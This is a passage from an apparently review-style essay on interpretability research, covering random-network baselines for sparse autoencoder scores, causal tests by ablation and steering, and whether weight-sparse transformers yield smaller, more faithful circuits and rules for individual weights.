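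In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network fresh random numbers for every token, so the same word got different numbers each time it appeared. Features from this control scored close to chance, so the test doesn't give everything a high score.

Random networks can do well because they still process the same word in much the same way each time. A dictionary feature in a random network might fire only for the word "apple", and the explanation "the word 'apple'" would then be accurate even though the network had learned nothing about apples. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this account when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In later layers, features became less tied to single tokens in trained networks but remained closely tied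 to them in random networks.

Other results show that random and trained networks can be told apart. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in scores for one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. *SAEBench* repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with tests that use labelled concepts. Autoencoders from the trained network did much better on most of these tests, including one that checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. Autoencoders from the random network did better on a test that checks whether removing a concept's features leaves other concepts intact.

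*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests a different check, which is whether the same features recur when autoencoders are retrained from different random starting points. It reports high detection scores for both a trained GPT-2 and a random copy, but the random network's features didn't recur. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something of value in a trained network, and they don't rule out that autoencoders do.

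Scores can also stay high when the network is trained but part of the autoencoder is random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze at random values either the features' directions or the weights that determine when the features fire, and trained the rest as usual. In a third version, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. These versions reached an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Researchers could also use them to edit the model's factual answers about as well (0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders).

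That seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that features from a random autoencoder scored barely above chance. This may be because Korznikov's team let the remaining parts of the autoencoder adapt to the network. Even an arbitrary direction may pick out similar passages if the autoencoder learns a high enough threshold for it. Similarly, random directions in BERT had exemplars with a clear pattern.

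Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether autoencoders recovered them. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. A dictionary could therefore look clear and reconstruct a layer fairly well while missing most of the layer's rare features.

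Experiments on constrained units need a similar baseline, using an untrained copy of the constrained network to show how much of the explanation score comes from training. A constraint could raise scores by turning units into detectors for single words, and an untrained network might contain detectors that are just as good.

### Changing one attribute of an image

A unit that seems to respond to a concept may instead respond to something that usually appears with it. For example, a unit that fires for birds with striped bellies might be responding to the forest behind them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped.

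They first used labelled images to find a small group of dictionary features that together fired when an attribute was present. They then checked whether the group responded to the change. For an attribute that the second image adds, the response is

response = share of pairs where the group fires for the second image − share where it fires for the first

If the group for "striped belly" fires for 70% of the striped birds and 20% of the otherwise identical solid ones, the response is 0.5. If it fires for 70% of both, the response is zero, and the group's apparent link with stripes came from something else in the images.

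Features that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the changes, so the evidence from labels was useful. But as dictionaries grew, their features matched the labels more closely and tended to respond worse to the changes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is consistent with the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in large dictionaries for language models.

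Their two measures were also the only ones they tried that reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The main limit is that both depend on people's labels, as Network Dissection does. The test also changes the image, not the unit, so it shows what makes features fire but not what the network does with them.

### From activation to effect

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of neurons by swapping their activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons represents the year in the prompt, replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from the first prompt should change the model's answer to 2001.

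The researchers ran tests of this kind for common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 27% of GPT-4's explanations. They chose neurons by their explanation scores, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences. Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activations did much better than either. The network evidently had neurons that carried these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to finding them.

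Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer. Arora and colleagues later found such a case in their "say a capital" group, but they had started with neurons that had a large influence on the output and then looked at their descriptions. This is probably a better way to find neurons that matter than starting with the descriptions.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* examines steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders for three language models and steered with 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model rated the text on whether it expressed the feature's concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. A zero on any of these made the overall score zero, so text that expressed the concept but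 ignored the instruction would fail.

Autoencoders with more interpretable features were only slightly better for steering. When autoencoders were compared in pairs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared for those with many active features. The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's predictions of the next token. This improved steering by about half over the best earlier selection method, but among these features the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to around zero.

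The study compares averages for whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether the clearer features within one autoencoder steer better than the rest. Steering can also push a feature's activation higher than any natural text would, so a feature that steers badly may still behave as described at ordinary activation levels.

Ablation avoids that problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observed activations and outputs generally don't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose units A and B always fire together on natural text, and the output depends on only one of them. The observations would be the same whether that unit was A or B, so no statistic computed from them could predict the effect of ablating A.

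In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked features by how closely they were associated with the answer. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example as an illustration after their main analysis, but their general results agree with it.

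Those results compare two ways of predicting whether an ablation will raise or lower the probability of the answer. One uses the association between a feature's activation and the output. The other uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation:

predicted change ≈ sum of (change in each activation × its gradient)

Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, the gradient gave the right direction for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect, and the association for only 17–35%. The association did worse than random guessing between a rise and a fall, probably in part because it used activations only at the last token of the prompt. If a feature never fires there, the association predicts no change, which is wrong for any ablation that had an effect.

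Guo and colleagues tested statistical rankings, not written explanations. But an explanation written from exemplars also rests on observed activations, so their argument applies to it too. Researchers who want to know what a constrained unit does have to intervene on it or calculate its gradient, even if its exemplars look clear.

### Five medical experts

Some explanations predict activations well. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for a system that finds medical passages relevant to a question. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and five medical experts used the descriptions to judge whether passages would activate the features. The experts' average ratings were correct for 27 of 30 passages, compared with about 15 expected from guessing, and all three errors were false negatives.

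This is stronger evidence than convincing exemplars, because the experts had to predict activations from a description. However, the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. If those came from the dictionary of 3,072 features that the paper mainly analyses, they were among the top 2%. Half of the passages activated the feature being tested, so the problem with rare units applies here too. With no false positives among 15 inactive passages, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 18%.

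The automated results cover more features but are weaker. A language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with whether a feature was active on new passages from the same medical collection. On five other collections, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. Given the BERT experiment, we couldn't assume that the correlations would stay positive on text the autoencoder had never seen, but they did. The features were also easier to predict than the dimensions of the original embeddings.

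The effect of these features on the output is known exactly, because the system scores each passage by multiplying each feature's activation for the question by its activation for the passage and adding the products. For a question about kidney stones and quality of life, the feature "quality of life" contributed 0.581 × 0.514, or about 0.30, to the score of a relevant passage and about 0.18 to that of an irrelevant one. Bouchacourt and Brison used the same arithmetic to explain a mistake. For a question about laboratory tests for newborns who take retinoids, the system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and one containing the answer 23rd. The features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance had outweighed the one for infant health.

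Even here, a feature's name can mislead. One feature that fired for the kidney-stone question is named "pandemic impact", although the question mentions only the impact of kidney stones. The arithmetic shows exactly how much that feature added to each passage's score, but its name seems too narrow for what it responds to.

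## Do explanations predict more in networks trained with sparse weights?

Explanations probably predict more in networks trained with sparse weights, but the best evidence concerns single weights rather than units. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for short rules that reliably predict where a weight matters. They found one for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in a sparse transformer, compared with 1.5% of the weights in an ordinary transformer with the same architecture. They found no such rule for most of the sparse network's nonzero weights.

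### Keeping one weight in a thousand

An ordinary transformer is dense, meaning almost none of its weights are zero. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and lowered the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

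The networks also had a milder limit on activity, which allowed about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that some limit of this kind helps, so their results don't come from sparse weights alone.

Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but takes much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a weight-sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense network of similar ability. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the networks interpretable, and they doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review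 of the field, also gives unstable training and scaling as the method's main limitations.

Limiting only the activations may hurt performance less than limiting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, a small network with only eight active neurons per layer matched the loss of a dense network whose feedforward layers were an eighth as wide. But it was trained on simple children's stories, so the effect on performance could be quite different for a larger model.

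### Circuits 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 when everything outside the circuit is frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

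A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons or channels that carry information into, out of or within a layer, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with a similar loss on ordinary code. Ablating only the circuit in a sparse network badly damaged the network's performance on the task, so the network did depend on those nodes.

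The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve some purpose outside the task.

Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict how the network would handle new inputs. To decide whether to close one list or two, the network averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore expected the network to mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did, even without pruning. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence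 that the explanation is at least partly right about the sparse network, and perhaps about the dense ones too.

A small circuit gives a person much less to follow when tracing a calculation by hand, but Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

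### Edges or nodes?

Part of a 16-fold difference could come from counting edges rather than nodes. Suppose a circuit has ten nodes in one layer and ten in the next. A dense network connects them with 100 edges. If nine in ten weights are zero, about ten edges remain, but a person still has 20 nodes to understand.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that removing weights from a vision transformer left its circuits with fewer weights but slightly more nodes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained dense network's weights, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes of image had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, roughly the reduction expected from removing weights throughout the network. These circuits contained around 15.8% of the network's nodes, compared with 15.0% in the original.

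The pruned network's neurons weren't clearer either. Zhang measured how well the neurons that mattered most for a class distinguished that class from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.853 in the original network and 0.791 in the pruned one, which had 70% of its weights removed. A dense network that received the same further training scored 0.773, so the further training probably caused the drop, rather than the sparsity.

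Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can learn calculations that work with few weights, whereas pruning removes weights from calculations that a dense network has already learned. That would explain why Gao and colleagues got a different result, but the difference could also be because their networks processed code instead of images.

The advantage of sparse training doesn't depend entirely on counting edges, though its size varies with the task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication on language models, counted nodes instead. It compared sparse and dense transformers trained on simple stories. The sparse networks had smaller circuits on two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one,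 and the difference was smaller.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

The same replication gives reason to doubt that the pruned circuits show how the full network works. Drori ran the pruning program on an absurd task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The program found a circuit that did this with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", took only about ten nodes, but there was no reason to expect the full network to contain a circuit for the absurd version at all. The program had evidently built a new calculation by choosing which nodes to remove.

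Some nodes also change meaning when the program removes the others. One node fires positively for male names in the full network but negatively for female names in the pruned one. Someone who explained this node from the pruned network would wrongly describe what it does in the full network.

The circuits can also fail on new text. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either read the first name or read the second and choose the opposite pronoun. Drori pruned one network 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full network gave the right pronoun 81% probability on average in such sentences, so it can't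 have been relying on the second name to choose the opposite pronoun.

One cause may be LayerNorm, which enlarges the signals left after pruning because their total is smaller. A few nodes can then seem to produce an effect that many nodes produced together. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its value in the full network, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one network but worse in another.

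Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and takes no position on sparse training itself. That seems right, but the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller relies on pruning, so it needs retesting with a method that gives more faithful circuits. Drori's criticism applies less to the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand, and least to the one that predicted the full network's mistakes on long lists.

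Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem when they trained transformers to predict steps in logical proofs. The circuits of a dense network and a network with 75% of its weights at zero appeared to share many attention heads, but much of this agreement disappeared when they broke ties between equally important heads at random. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random ones would. Whether sparse and dense networks seem to solve the task in the same way therefore depends on how the circuits are compared.

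Sparse training may not be necessary for small circuits. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates matrices from trained dense networks, each as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates a new set of units between the two, each with few connections. At the same level of accuracy, circuits made from these units needed fewer edges and units than those made with transcoders. Like dictionary learning, this method could make the large amount of compute that sparse training needs harder to justify.

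### Removing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid much of the trouble with pruning because they remove only one weight and leave the rest of the network as it was. They test whether a simple rule can predict where in a text that weight matters:

1. Run the network over a large body of text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero.
2. Find the positions where the network's predictions changed most, taking enough of them to cover 90% of the total change.
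3. Show these positions to a language model and have it write 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that looks at a token and up to eight tokens on either side, and returns true or false.
4. Remove the weight again, but restore it wherever a rule is true. Score all the rules this way and keep the best one.

Let *D* be the rise in the network's loss when the weight is missing everywhere. *D*ᵣ is the rise when the weight is present only where the rule is true, and *D*ₙ is the rise when it is present only where the rule is false. Then

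recovery = 1 − *D*ᵣ / *D*

inverse = 1 − *D*ₙ / *D*

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040, and the rule is "the token is 'import' or 'from'". Restoring the weight only at those words leaves the loss 0.00004 above normal, so recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.00040 = 0.90. Restoring it everywhere except those words leaves the loss 0.00036 above normal, so the inverse is 0.10. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.10, so it is 0.90. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a real weight with this rule in the network that Gao and colleagues trained, with 100% recovery and a 0% inverse.

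A weight counts as interpretable if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25 and the rule is true at no more than half of all positions. Without the last condition, a rule that is always true would get a perfect score, because it would restore the weight everywhere. The condition should also keep random rules from scoring much above 0.5, since a rule that is true at a random 40% of positions should recover about 40% of the effect.

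The inverse usually adds little information beyond the recovery. If a weight's effects at different positions simply add up, the recovery and the inverse must total 1. The total can differ from 1 because attention carries the effect of a change to later positions, but it is between 0.98 and 1.06 in the examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give.

The threshold is also fairly lenient for broad rules. A rule that is true at half of all positions passes if 75% of the weight's effect falls there. The weight would then matter only three times as much, on average, at positions that fit the rule as at those that don't. A rule about two keywords with the same recovery would be far more informative about the weight.

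An important strength of the test is that a computer can run the rules directly, so nobody has to interpret what "related to" means. Detection and simulation scores, by contrast, depend on how well a judge applies an explanation.

### Good rules on old text and on new text

When the best of 100 rules is chosen, some of the chosen rules will probably fit by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore rescored the chosen rules on ten separate samples of held-out text. They count a weight toward their robust rate only if its rule passes on this new text and its score is confidently above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

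They tested one sparse network from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense network from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model trained on general text. The percentages exclude zero weights. The last column is the robust rate divided by the rate on the original text.

| Network | Training text | Interpretable on the original text | Robust rate on held-out text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
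| Sparse (Gao and colleagues) | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% | 0.40 |
| Sparse (Drori) | simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% | 0.45 |
| Dense (Drori) | simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% | 0.11 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | general text | 12.0% | 0.4% | 0.03 |

The fairest comparison is between the two networks trained on simple stories, since they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse network's rate is 1.6 times the dense network's on the original text and 6.4 times on held-out text. Scoring rules only on the text they came from would have made the constraint's effect look modest, because it would not have shown that most of the dense network's apparently good rules were unreliable.

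Correcting for chance widens the gap between sparse and dense networks, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say, but only as a ratio. The difference in percentage points is 8.2 on the original text and 8.1 on held-out text. Between the Gao network and Pythia, the difference shrinks from 25.3 points to 14.6. So the correction strengthens the case that sparse networks' explanations are more reliable, but it also lowers the share of the sparse networks that anyone can claim to have explained.

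Other percentages from the same work are based on less strict measures. *The Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Are Interpretable* (2026), the conference version, gives 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones, where passing means passing a single check on held-out text. Another abstract gives 12–31% for sparse networks, which is also above the robust rates of 9.6% and 15.0%.

If the four networks rank in the same order on the single check, the two story networks score about 17% and 9% on it, a ratio of roughly two. Most of the ratio's increase to 6.4 would then come from requiring a confident result rather than from using new text.

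### Is the test fair to dense networks?

Requiring confidence favours weights with large effects, because random variation between samples matters less for them. Removing one weight changes the loss by about 0.001 at most and often by less than 0.000001. A dense network spreads its computation over many more weights, so each one tends to have a smaller effect. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim drew new text, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights remained in the sparse networks, but only 47% remained in Pythia. Testing on much more text would reduce this noise and might show that more of the dense networks' rules are reliable.

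Dense networks may also have more redundant weights. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, even if the pair has a clear role. Ablating single weights would miss that role, so ablating larger groups might show a smaller difference between sparse and dense networks.

The advantage of sparse networks is real despite these objections. If the effects of a dense network's weights are too small and scattered to explain one by one, that is part of why the network is hard to understand. But the test can't distinguish weights that have several meanings from weights that do very little.

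The Gao network's high rate is harder to interpret because its training text, Python code, also differs from the others'. Python has keywords and strict punctuation, which suit rules about nearby tokens. The original Python text isn't public, so the researchers also had to use a substitute.

The share of weights that passed also depended on the language model. It differed by up to about 30 percentage points across the four models Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried, with stronger models finding more good rules. The networks ranked in the same order with every model and at every threshold tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any one percentage. No independent replication of the percentages seems to have appeared yet.

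### From weights to units

A rule for a weight describes when the weight matters but not what it does. For example, "the token is 'import' or 'from'" doesn't specify which next words the weight makes more likely. The rules also can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", or anything that depends on distant text. Some of the unexplained weights may have a clear role that a few lines of Python can't describe. One weight helps keep the network from closing a string too early. Its best rule scored −0.98 when limited to the current token, but 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight tokens.

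Many of the unexplained weights have very small effects, and most of the weights with the largest effects in sparse networks were interpretable. The robust rate may therefore understate how much of the network's behaviour the rules cover.

A neuron can be hard to understand even when its individual weights are clear. In Drori's sparse network, one neuron fires strongly for verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and anyone who saw its exemplars would probably call it a speech-verb detector. It has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the 20 with the largest effects into five groups, including six weights that respond to verbs of speech, three that lower the neuron's activation for verbs of thought, and seven that respond to punctuation. Not all of their rules passed the threshold, and the effects of the other 66 weights were too small to study. "Speech-verb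 detector" describes the neuron's strongest activations well but leaves out much of what determines them.

Some neurons in the Gao network mean one thing when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a neuron that activates most positively on the Python keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". Lin and colleagues label the two directions separately. An experimenter could count this neuron as one polysemantic unit or as two clear ones, and the choice would affect any comparison with neurons from a dense network. Lin and colleagues also had to write a new program to generate explanations for this network, because existing ones produced labels as vague as "snippets of code". They warn that their labels are not yet fully validated.

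Most of the rules are only two to four lines long, so someone who knows Python could read them easily. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't ask anyone to predict a weight's effect or to work out what a neuron does from the rules for its weights. In the SoLU experiment, people rated whole neurons, but nobody tested their explanations on new text. The missing experiment for weight-sparse networks would ask people to explain randomly chosen neurons from a sparse and a dense network, without knowing which is which, and then use those explanations to predict activations on held-out text.
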